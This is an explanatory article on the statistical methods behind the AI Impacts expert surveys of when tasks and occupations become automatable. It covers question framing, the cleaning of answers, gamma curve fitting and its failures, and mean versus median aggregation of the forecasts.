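# Combining expert forecasts of when tasks become automatable, and telling real shifts from drift

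## What the surveys ask and what an answer looks like

Surveys of AI timelines collect researchers' estimates of when machines will be able to do particular kinds of work, from folding laundry to every job people now hold. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organisation, has run it four times with academic collaborators, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and at the end of 2024.

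Newspapers and policy papers usually quote the survey results as single dates. The 2023 survey, for instance, gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the 2022 survey gave 2060. Both dates are calculated in several steps from three numbers given by each respondent, so whether the thirteen-year difference means that researchers changed their minds depends partly on those steps.

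### Who answers

The organisers email invitations to authors with a recent paper at one of a few leading machine-learning venues. In the first round, they contacted 1,634 authors and got 352 replies (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the rounds of 2022 and 2023. For the 2024 round, the Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). The analysts kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people they had invited by mistake.

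| Round | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | The 2022 authors at six venues, including those two | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | The 2023 authors at the same six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

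In 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50 each to complete a questionnaire that took about 15 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to limit self-selection by people with strong opinions about it.

To keep the questionnaire short, the organisers give each respondent a random selection of the questions, so no published date is based on answers from all of these people. In 2023 each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, which left around 250 estimates per task. The 2023 date for machines that can do every task is based on 1,714 answers, and the date for machines that can do every job is based on 774, mostly from different people. In 2022 the same dates were based on 461 and 202 answers.

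Random assignment also lets the organisers test how wording affects answers. If two random groups get different versions of a question and their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible, because it is the only systematic difference between the groups.

### Feasibility, not adoption

The 39 task questions are about when a task becomes "feasible", meaning that at least one of the richest labs "could implement it in less than a year". Respondents must ignore whether any lab would choose to. A laundry-folding robot is therefore feasible once a rich lab could build one within a year, even if none exists yet. Most task descriptions also set a performance standard. The robot, for example, must fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The organisers kept 32 of the tasks unchanged from 2022 and added seven in 2023, including wiring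 a new house from a one-sentence instruction.

Two further questions concern human work as a whole. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do each occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

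Readers often miss that instruction. FAOL would arrive on the day machines could do all existing jobs better and for less money, even if laws, unions and habit kept a person in every one of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, wrongly states that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". A machine that operates better than any surgeon but at ten times the cost fails the test for both HLMI and FAOL, whereas the definition of a feasible task has no condition on price.

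Respondents date HLMI and FAOL decades apart, even though the two look close to interchangeable, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The questions are presented differently, however. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before people answer the FAOL question, they give dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name a job that they expect to be among the last to be automated.

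### One belief, two ways of asking

Whatever the milestone, a respondent supplies three pairs, each made of a number of years and a probability. The organisers collect the pairs in two ways:

- In the fixed-probabilities framing they name 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent fills in how many years will pass before the milestone is that likely.
- In the fixed-years framing they name 10, 20 and 50 years, and the respondent fills in how likely the milestone is by then.

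For HLMI, the last fixed horizon is 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in an earlier round, and the organisers have kept it so that the rounds stay comparable. They randomly assign half the respondents to each framing, and each respondent keeps the same framing throughout.

An imaginary researcher who takes the survey in 2023 with a perfectly settled view of the HLMI question would answer each framing as follows.

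| Framing | The question supplies | She supplies | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% | 8 years | 2031 |
| Fixed probabilities | 50% | 25 years | 2048 |
| Fixed probabilities | 90% | 60 years | 2083 |
| Fixed years | 10 years | 15% | 2033 |
| Fixed years | 20 years | 40% | 2043 |
| Fixed years | 40 years | 75% | 2063 |

On a graph with years from the survey along the bottom and probability up the side, her fixed-probabilities answer is three points, at (8, 10%), (25, 50%) and (60, 90%). Her fixed-years answer is three more, at (10, 15%), (20, 40%) and (40, 75%). A single smooth, rising curve passes through all six. That curve is her cumulative distribution function, or CDF, written F(t), which gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years.

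In this notation, a respondent given the fixed-years framing estimates F(10), F(20) and F(40). One given the fixed-probabilities framing estimates Q(0.1), Q(0.5) and Q(0.9), where Q(p), the p-quantile, is the number of years at which F reaches probability p. Grace and colleagues pointed out in their paper on the 2016 round that the two framings sample different points on the same curve and are otherwise logically equivalent. In practice, respondents given fixed years give later dates than those given fixed probabilities.

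A CDF can level off but never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2033 has also arrived by 2043. Some people still give lower probabilities for later years. In 2023 the analysts threw out 555 such answers out of 17,793 across all the milestones.

Her 50% quantile, 25 years, is her horizon for an even chance of HLMI. Adding it to the survey date gives her 50% year, 2048. The distinction matters when comparing surveys. If she repeats "25 years" in a survey one year later, her horizon is the same but her 50% year moves to 2049.

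Statisticians also call the 50% quantile the median of her distribution, which describes her own uncertainty. This literature also uses "median" for the middle answer when all respondents are ranked by the number they gave to one question. That median depends on how answers are spread across the group. Percentiles of respondents come from the same ranking, so 15% of people gave a number at or below the 15th percentile answer, and 15% gave one at or above the 85th.

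### The raw answers for HLMI

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from the 2023 round. When plotted on the graph described above, the answers about a milestone fall on three horizontal lines, at 10%, 50% and 90%, and three vertical lines, at the fixed years. For HLMI, the answers along the horizontal lines were as follows, in years from the survey.

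| Probability of HLMI | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41.2 |
| 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | about 457,000 |

The median column shows a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Each figure is the median answer to a separate question, so the three need not come from the same person. The columns on either side show how widely respondents disagreed. For a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% of them gave 7 years or fewer (2030 at the latest), and another 15% gave 50 years or more (2073 at the earliest).

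The mean column is absurdly high because a few enormous answers outweigh all the others. An average of 1,310 years would put even odds of HLMI in the fourth millennium, although 85% of respondents named a horizon of 50 years or less. Answers can't go below zero years, but they have no upper limit. Among the 875 people whose fixed-probabilities answers the analysts used, one reply of a million years is enough to add more than 1,100 years to the mean.

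The mean for 90% depends almost entirely on how the analysts coded answers of "never" or "infinity", which they replaced with 100,000,000 years. Four such entries divided among 875 respondents come to 457,143 years, which matches the mean in the table. A different placeholder would give a different mean, and in 2022 the analysts instead used the largest number that any other respondent had given. The median is barely affected, because "never" counts as one answer at the high end, just as 200 years would.

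Extreme answers distort the mean much less when people give probabilities rather than years, because no answer can exceed 100%. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability of HLMI was 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The means were somewhat higher, at 18.3%, 34.7% and 54.6%, but still broadly similar.

The problem with averaging years predates ESPAI. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled the participants of two sets of conferences, the members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that 170 of 549 people replied. The survey used the fixed-probabilities framing and a looser definition of HLMI than ESPAI's, under which a machine need only match a typical person in most professions. Other things being equal, that definition should lead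 to earlier dates.

| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 |

The same replies put an even chance of HLMI at 2040 if we take the median and at 2081 if we take the mean. Müller and Bostrom explained that outliers can lie far in the future but not far in the past. The means stayed plausible only because respondents picked a year from a list that stopped at 5000, and those who ticked "never" were left out of the averages. Even so, one person changing their answer from 2040 to 5000 would have raised the mean for a 50% chance by about 18 years. Leaving out the "never" answers also means that the mean of 2183 for a 90% chance ignores the 28 people, one respondent in six, who thought HLMI would never be that likely.

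### From answers to a date

Publishing only the median answer is reasonable for a single question in a single framing. It doesn't work when the analysts want one date from all respondents, because half of them gave years for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. A full curve for each person solves this problem, since anyone can use it to find the probability for any year or the year for any probability. The ESPAI analysts therefore go through four steps.

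1. They clean the answers. They discard incomplete and descending ones, replace "never" with a very large number, and turn a calendar year such as 2033 into the 10 years that the respondent evidently meant.
2. They fit a curve to each respondent's three points, normally the CDF of a gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times. The respondents play no part in this. As Adamczewski notes, they typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve.
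3. They combine the curves, from both framings together, by averaging the probabilities at each year. AI Impacts, in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), calls the result the "aggregate forecast".
4. They find the point at which the combined curve reaches 50% and add that number of years to the date of the survey.

In 2023, the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% at 24 years, or 2047. The median answer in the fixed-probabilities framing was 20 years, which would have given 2043.

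## Turning three numbers into a probability curve

A respondent who gives probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years says nothing directly about year 24 or year 100. A fitted curve fills in those years, which lets analysts combine the two framings and compare rounds by calendar year. The fixed-years question about HLMI referred to 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 round and to 2033, 2043 and 2063 a year later, so the raw answers from the two rounds never concern the same date. Adamczewski makes this point and adds that the raw answers may be preferable for a single question in a single framing, because the analyst supplies everything the curve shows away from the three points.

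### Cleaning the answers

Grace and colleagues removed some answers before fitting curves, for reasons they list in an appendix to their paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. One answer here means all three pairs that a person gave for one milestone.

| Reason for removal | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall as the years go on | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
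| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| Answers before cleaning | 5,218 | 17,793 |

If no answer appears in two rows, the analysts removed 4.2% of the answers in 2022 and 7.6% in 2023.

The second rule covers cases such as a person who answers 20%, 30% and 50% for the three fixed years. These answers form a valid rising curve, but they also add up to 100%, so the person may have misread the question and split the whole probability among three periods. The cumulative figures would then be 20%, 50% and 100%. The analysts assume this misreading only if the same person also gave falling probabilities for another milestone. Somebody who misread every question but happened to give rising numbers each time stays in the data.

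The appendix isn't entirely consistent. One passage counts 206 people with falling probabilities in 2023 and 67 whose answers added up to 100%, while another counts 196 and 7. The second passage also replaces "never" with 100,000,000 years but omits the different rule for 2022. The 100% rule removed fewer than 1% of all answers, so the published dates can hardly depend on which count is right.

Other rules repair answers. The analysts remove stray text, so that "<20" becomes 20, and they treat any number of years between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year. This second rule would turn a sincere answer of 2,500 years into 477 but leave 5,000 years unchanged.

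The appendix has no rule for horizons of thousands of years or for probabilities of 0% and 100%. These answers stay as typed, apart from that calendar-year correction to horizons. Probabilities of 0% and 100% are common. In 2023, more than a quarter of those who gave a probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073 answered 100%, and the median answer for FAOL within ten years was 0%. Keeping these extreme answers preserves what people said, but the curves must then be fitted to them.

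### The gamma distribution

A gamma distribution describes a positive waiting time with two numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. Its density, which shows how the probability is spread over possible arrival times t, is

f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k), for t > 0.

Adding up the density from zero to t gives the CDF:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) · e^(−u) du.

Here Γ(k), the gamma function, is the same integral carried on to infinity. Dividing by it makes the curve level off at exactly 100%.

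The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis. Time enters the CDF only as t/θ, so doubling θ doubles the time to reach any given probability. For example, a respondent's 50% point would move from 20 years to 40.

The shape, k, controls how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is the probability per year that the milestone arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. With a shape of 1, the hazard is constant. With a shape above 1, it starts at zero and climbs towards 1/θ per year, and with a shape below 1, it starts high and falls towards the same level. When k is a whole number, the gamma distribution gives the total time needed for k steps in a row, each with a constant hazard and an average duration of θ.

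That picture might suit a milestone that requires several breakthroughs one after another. But the ESPAI analysts don't use it to justify the gamma, and Adamczewski found no justification in any earlier analysis of the survey.

Since the scale stretches all horizons equally, the ratios between a respondent's horizons depend only on the shape:

| Shape | 50% horizon ÷ 10% horizon | 90% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
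|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

In a gamma curve, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 10% horizon determines the ratio of the 90% horizon to the 50% horizon. For example, if a respondent's 50% horizon is twice the 10% horizon, a gamma curve fits all three answers only if the 90% horizon is about 1.8 times the 50% horizon. In general, a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two points exactly but will miss the third unless it happens to lie on the same curve.

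### Finding the closest curve

Because an exact match is usually impossible, the analysts look for the shape and scale that come closest. For the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues used least squares, and later rounds kept the method. If a respondent's three pairs are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), a computer searches for the k and θ that minimise

S = (F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)².

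The curve is fitted by minimising a quantity called the loss function. It measures every miss vertically, in probability, whichever number the respondent supplied, so the same formula works for both framings.

A respondent whose answers match the 2023 HLMI medians gives 5 years for 10%, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. The ratios between successive answers are 4 and 2.5, close to the row for a shape of 1.5, so a gamma curve should fit well.

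| | By 5 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Shape 1.5, scale 17 | 10.1% | 49.8% | 88.3% | 0.00031 |
| Shape 1.6, scale 15.5 | 9.4% | 50.3% | 89.5% | 0.00007 |

The first curve already fits well. Nearly all of its loss comes from the last point, where it falls 1.7 percentage points short. Continuing the search to a shape of about 1.6 spreads the error over all three points and brings the curve within one percentage point of each. The curve then reaches 50% at 19.9 years, almost exactly the respondent's answer.

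### A respondent whom the gamma cannot fit

Suppose someone answers 10, 20 and 150 years. They think the milestone will probably come soon, but that if it doesn't, a serious obstacle may delay it for a century or more. That view is coherent, but no single shape fits both ratios. The ratio of 150 to 20 is 7.5, which requires a shape below 0.5, and such a shape would make the ratio of 20 to 10 about 29 or more instead of 2.

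A gamma curve with shape 4.5 and scale 4.8 passes almost exactly through the first two points, at 10.0% and 49.9%. But it reaches 90% at 35 years, more than a century earlier than the respondent's answer. At 150 years, the curve gives a chance of about one in two billion that the milestone is still to come, while the respondent gave one in ten.

Least squares fitting still gives this curve, or one very near it. The respondent's third probability was 90% and no curve can go above 100%, so overshooting that point adds at most (1.00 − 0.90)² = 0.01 to the loss. Any gamma curve that was noticeably lower at the third point would increase the loss at the first two points by more than it reduced the loss at the third.

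In the badly fitted answers from 2023, Adamczewski found that the fitted curve tends to match two points closely and miss the third badly. The one it misses is always the 10% or the 90% point. In one example, a respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, or odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve put the odds at roughly 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold error. The same error in the odds would turn a 50% chance into more than 99.8%.

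He ranked the fits from best to worst and looked at examples from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. At about the 84th percentile, the curve was off by a factor of 13 in the odds at the 10% point. He judged informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

### Squared error and log loss

Adamczewski blames the loss function for the worst of these errors, and recommends log loss instead:

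L = −Σ [pᵢ · ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) · ln(1 − F(tᵢ))].

As the fitted probability approaches 100%, 1 − F(t) approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so the penalty from the second term grows without limit. Even a perfect fit leaves some log loss, so the table below shows only the loss above that minimum, for a point where the respondent said 90%.

| Fitted probability | Squared error | Extra log loss |
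|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0100 | 1.06 |
| The shape-4.5 curve at year 150 | 0.0100 | 1.83 |

Moving from 99.9% to near certainty adds almost nothing to the squared error, but each additional nine (99.99%, 99.999%) adds about 0.23 to the log loss. Adamczewski argues that log loss is the right measure for probabilities because a difference of 0.05 reflects a much larger difference in belief near certainty than near even odds. In his refitted examples, the curves no longer miss any point by a wide margin.

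They fit the tail better but the earlier years worse. For the answer 10, 20 and 150 years, log loss leads to a gamma curve with a shape of about 0.8 and a scale of about 70. That curve is close at the far end, with 92% by year 150, but it gives 21% at year 10, where the respondent said 10%, and 35% at year 20, where the respondent said 50%. It reaches 50% after 35 years instead of 20.

The better loss therefore depends on the use. For studying what individuals believe about unlikely outcomes, squared error produces badly misleading curves in a sizeable minority of cases. If the aim is a single 50% year, squared error at least preserves the 50% answer, while a log-loss fit to the same inflexible family of curves may not.

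A third option is squared error in years, which measures how far the curve's horizon for each probability lies from the respondent's. tadamcz includes it in *espai*, the public code for Adamczewski's reanalysis. It has the reverse problem, because distant answers would dominate the fit. Missing a 150-year answer by 115 years would add 13,225 to the loss, while missing a 10-year answer by 5 years would add only 25.

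### What happens to "never"

The same problem is clearest when a respondent says that a milestone will never be 90% likely. Suppose the answers are 10 years, 20 years and "never". Any gamma curve that passes near the first two points reaches 100% long before the 100,000,000 years used as a placeholder for "never", so the third answer adds 0.01 to the squared error whichever of these curves is chosen and doesn't affect the choice. The result is again the curve with shape 4.5 and scale 4.8, which gives a 90% chance within 35 years even though the respondent said the chance would never be that high.

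Grace and colleagues report that the number used for "never" made little difference to their analysis. For a respondent like this one, that is because the answer has no effect on the least-squares fit, whichever enormous number replaces it.

Log loss would handle the placeholder even worse. A log-loss fit can't leave out the third point, so it would flatten the entire curve to keep the probability near 90% at year 100,000,000. The curve would give about 30% at both 10 and 20 years, and the arbitrary placeholder would set the respondent's 50% year at more than ten thousand years from now.

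Changing the loss function can't solve this, because every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%. To represent someone who sees a 30% chance that the milestone never arrives, a curve would have to level off at 70%. Medical statisticians make such curves for illnesses from which some patients recover for good, by multiplying an ordinary CDF by a ceiling below 1. But the ceiling would be a third number to estimate from three points, and most respondents' answers contain little information about it. ESPAI's analysts fit ordinary gamma curves, so the fitted forecasts assign no probability to the milestone never arriving.

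### Answers that stop far short of 50%

Even a curve that passes through all three points can be mostly guesswork.

In 2023 the median answers about FAOL in the fixed-years framing were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. If one person had given all three answers, all we would know about when their probability reaches 50% is that it isn't within 50 years. Estimating that year requires extending the curve, and different families of curves extend it differently.

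Two common alternatives to the gamma are the Weibull and the lognormal. The Weibull has the CDF F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^c), with a shape c and a scale λ. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. Each has two adjustable parameters, so each can pass exactly through 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years.

| Family | By 10 years | By 20 years | By 50 years | By 93 years | 50% horizon | 90% horizon |
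|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.6% | 2% | 10% | 28% | 142 years | 277 years |
| Gamma | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% | 159 years | 371 years |
| Lognormal | 0.4% | 2% | 10% | 22% | 229 years | 1,047 years |

All three curves also come within a percentage point of the 0% answer at ten years, so this respondent's answers don't favour one over another. But the Weibull reaches 50% in 2165, the gamma in 2182 and the lognormal in 2252.

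The families imply different hazards after the last year in the question. The gamma here has a shape of about 2 and a scale of about 96, so its hazard rises but never exceeds 1/96, or about 1% a year. The Weibull's hazard keeps rising without limit. The lognormal's hazard eventually falls, which is why its last 10% of probability lies more than a thousand years away. A respondent might hold any of these views, but the survey has no questions about them.

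People given the fixed-probabilities framing did estimate how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL, and their median answer was 70 years. We can't use that answer to decide which extension is correct, because the two framings produce different forecasts even at horizons that don't require extending a curve.

The most extreme case is a person who answers 0% three times. At least 15% of the fixed-years answers about FAOL put the chance within 50 years at 0%, and unless those people gave falling probabilities, they also answered 0% for the earlier years. No gamma curve fits three zeros best, because a longer scale always reduces the squared error a little further. The person's 50% year therefore depends on where the software stops searching.

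### What a better fit changes

Adamczewski tried several ways of removing the gamma's constraints. He fitted the Weibull and the generalised gamma, a family with three adjustable numbers that includes the gamma and the Weibull as special cases. After trying many cases, he concluded that three adjustable numbers don't guarantee a match with three arbitrary points, though he says he has no proof.

Adamczewski prefers a set of interpolating curves that he developed himself. They pass smoothly through every point a respondent gives, however awkwardly placed, so they would match all three answers in the earlier example (10, 20 and 150 years). The algorithm is proprietary, so others can't inspect the full rule that shapes the curves between the points, but anyone can try the curves on the free MakeDistribution website. His code uses a paid version of the service, but he has published the fitted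 curves for the ESPAI data, so others can repeat his later calculations and check that the curves pass through the points.

These changes barely moved the combined forecast. When he averaged the individual curves, replacing squared error with log loss had almost no effect, and replacing the gamma with interpolating curves had only slightly more. The Weibull and the generalised gamma also made little difference. He rates the numerical impact of his own curves as "minimal", though he is highly confident they are an improvement. Because he developed the alternative himself, his finding that it hardly matters is more believable than a finding that it matters a lot would have been.

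The result is still surprising, because the odds can be wrong by a factor of several hundred and the 50% years depend on the choice of family. Adamczewski suggests that the effect may be small because most of the fits were acceptable, but writes that he doesn't fully understand it. In his plots, several groups of errors lean clearly in one direction, although in most of them about 80% of the errors are close to zero.

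This is largely because the combining step averages probabilities at each year, and most of the dramatic errors are small when measured as probabilities. The 777-fold error in the odds is a change from 90% to nearly 100%, or about ten percentage points. If 15% of respondents had errors of ten points in the same direction in the same year, the average would move by 1.5 points. In the fixed-years framing for HLMI, the mean probability rose from 34.7% at 20 years to 54.6% at 40 years, about one point a year, so an error of 1.5 points would shift the 50% year by only about a year and a half.

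Errors between the points can be larger. For the respondent who answered 10, 20 and 150 years, the squared-error curve gives 65% at year 24 and the log-loss curve gives 39%. If the curves for 15% of respondents differed that much, all in the same direction, the date would move by about four years. But errors in opposite directions cancel, and Adamczewski found that the two loss functions gave similar curves in most cases.

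The same reasoning applies to the choice of family. In the FAOL example, the three curves reach 50% between year 142 and year 229, but at year 93, when the survey's combined forecast for FAOL reached 50%, they are only six points apart, at 22%, 26% and 28%. The curves are nearly flat there, so a small difference in probability corresponds to a large difference in years. Similarly, a person who answered 0% three times adds nothing to the average at year 93, whether the software puts their 50% point at year 5,000 or at year 5 million.

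This protection depends on disagreement among respondents. When the average for FAOL reaches 50%, some people are already close to certain while others remain close to zero, and the choice of curve family matters little for either group. If everyone had given the answers in the FAOL example, the combined curve would match each person's curve, and its 50% year would differ by 87 years between the Weibull and the lognormal.

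The finding is therefore more secure for HLMI than for FAOL. HLMI's combined 50% point, at 24 years, lies between the fixed years of 20 and 40, so for half of the respondents the curve only has to interpolate between two answers. FAOL's combined 50% point is 43 years past the last fixed year. Adamczewski's results also omit the lognormal, the family that gave the latest date in the example. This omission is less serious because the generalised gamma can approach a lognormal as a limiting case, but answers like those in the example provide little basis for selecting that limit over any other.

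His rerun of the original method gives a rough sense of scale. Using gamma curves, squared error and averaged probabilities, his new code gave 2047 for HLMI, the same as the published year. For FAOL it gave 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116, although the method was nominally the same.

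## Combining many curves into one forecast

The 2023 round produced 1,714 fitted curves for HLMI, which its analysts had to combine into one. They could choose a year and combine everyone's probabilities for it (vertically on a graph of the curves), or choose a probability and combine the years when everyone's curves reach it (horizontally). Either method can use the mean or the median. For HLMI, the choice hardly moves the year when the combined forecast reaches 50%, but it changes how wide the forecast looks.

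### Four ways to combine

In the formulas below, n people respond, and Fᵢ(t) and Qᵢ(p) are the CDF and the p-quantile of respondent i.

- Mean aggregation averages the probabilities at each year: F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t). Statisticians call it the linear pool. Grace and colleagues use it for the published ESPAI dates.
- Quantile averaging averages the years at each probability: Q(p) = (1/n) · Σ Qᵢ(p).
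- Median aggregation takes the middle probability at each year: F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t).
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, Oᵢ = Fᵢ/(1 − Fᵢ), so that 80% becomes 4. The combined odds are O(t) = [O₁(t) · … · Oₙ(t)]^(1/n), and F(t) = O(t)/(1 + O(t)) turns them back into a probability.

The list has no separate entry for the median of the years because it gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Suppose there is an odd number of respondents, and consider the point 30% at year 20. The median probability at year 20 is at least 30% exactly when more than half of the respondents give at least 30% by then. Those same respondents reach 30% within 20 years, so this is also exactly when the median time to 30% is at most 20 years. The argument works for any year and any probability.

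The equivalence requires individual curves that rise continuously. With an even number of respondents, analysts usually take the point halfway between the two middle values, and the halfway point in probability isn't exactly the halfway point in years. With hundreds of respondents, the two middle values are normally so close that this makes no difference. Adamczewski suspected that the equivalence was a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a paper on combining expert judgments, shows that it holds under certain conditions.

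### Three respondents, four forecasts

Three imaginary respondents give the following numbers of years. The last two columns show the gamma curve that least squares fits to each.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2 | 7 | 15 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Middle | 5 | 20 | 50 | 1.6 | 15.5 |
| Late | 20 | 50 | 100 | 2.9 | 19.4 |

Reading the three curves at the same years gives the probabilities to combine:

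| Years from survey | Early | Middle | Late | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43% | 12% | under 1% | 19% | 12% |
| 20 | 96% | 50% | 10% | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 90% | 50% | 80% | 90% |

From the first year on, the early respondent always has the highest probability and the late one the lowest, so the median curve is simply the middle respondent's curve. Repeating the calculation for every year, and for the other two methods, gives these horizons:

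| Method | Years to 20% | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean aggregation | 6 | 19 | 50 |
| Median aggregation | 9 | 20 | 38 |
| Quantile averaging | 13 | 26 | 44 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Mean and median aggregation give almost the same 50% year, but the forecast takes 44 years to rise from 20% to 80% with the mean and 29 with the median. At year 6, the early respondent contributes 14 of the mean's 19 percentage points. At year 50, the late respondent is still at 50%, which keeps the mean at 80% even though the other two respondents are close to certain.

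The mean curve is what we would believe if we picked one of the three at random and adopted that person's forecast. It therefore includes two kinds of uncertainty: each person's own doubt and our doubt about whom to believe. For mean aggregation the two add up exactly:

variance of the combined forecast = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual expected dates.

A gamma distribution has an expected value of k·θ and a variance of k·θ². The three expected waits are about 8, 25 and 56 years. The variance of the combined forecast is the average individual variance, about 500, plus the variance between the expected waits, about 400, so disagreement among the respondents accounts for about 44% of it. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 30 years, compared with 20 years for the middle respondent alone.

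Quantile averaging keeps the same expected wait as mean aggregation, about 30 years here, but gives a narrower curve. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) shows that both properties hold in general. The geometric mean of odds gives the narrowest curve in this example because near-certain forecasts have very large odds, which strongly affect the result. By year 28, the early respondent's odds are more than 130 to 1. This raises the combined probability to 80%, even though the middle respondent gives about 66% and the late one about 20%.

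### Whose 50% year?

With mean aggregation, the year in which the combined curve reaches 50% isn't the median of the respondents' own 50% years. The two are a year apart in the example above, but the gap can be much larger.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 45 are certain that a milestone will arrive within 10 years. The other 55 each give it a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60. The average probability at year 20 is 0.45 × 100% + 0.55 × 10% = 50.5%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after about 20 years, while the median respondent's forecast takes 60 years to reach 50%.

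Using the median removes this gap. Taking the median probability at each year gives the same curve as taking the median year at each probability, so the combined curve reaches 50% in the median of the years when the individual curves reach 50%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes 2047 as a "median estimate" for HLMI, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) call it the "median year". The term is statistically correct, since 2047 is the 50% point of the averaged distribution. But a reader could easily conclude that half of the researchers thought the probability of HLMI would reach 50% by 2047, which is a different claim. Portfolio states that respondents had to estimate the year in which the probability reaches 50%, but half of them were given fixed years and never named such a year.

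### Mean and median in the 2023 data

Adamczewski computed the mean and median curves for HLMI, FAOL and the four occupations, using the original gamma fits. In all six cases the median curve starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median forecast is more concentrated. His preferred analysis, which uses the median and his own interpolating curves, gives 50% years for HLMI and FAOL very close to those from the published method.

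*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* offers a check from a different survey, which asked AI researchers and members of the public when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the mean and the median of the fitted curves side by side. For the AI researchers they were:

| Year | Mean probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.9% | 1.1% |
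| 2030 | 22.8% | 10.0% |
| 2040 | 40.5% | 33.0% |
| 2050 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| 2060 | 56.8% | 58.7% |

Again the curves cross near 50%. Both reach 50% in 2050, so comparing only that year would miss that their probabilities for 2025 differ by a factor of ten.

A minority of respondents can greatly shift the early part of an averaged curve, as the raw answers for FAOL show. Grace and colleagues report a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer for a 10% chance was 40 years, or 2063. In the fixed-years framing, the median probability for 2043 was only 2%, while the mean was 12.3%. The published 10% date is earlier than the median answers in either framing imply because some people gave much higher probabilities.

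At the late end, a minority has the opposite effect and delays the average curve. If a fifth of respondents give probabilities near zero for centuries, the average can't reach 80% until those probabilities start to rise. In the three-person example, multiplying the late respondent's answers by ten barely changes the average curve's 20% point and delays its 50% point by less than three years. But it moves the 80% point from 50 years to about 425, while the median curve doesn't change.

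Adamczewski's 2023 figures contain the same stretching:

| Milestone | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

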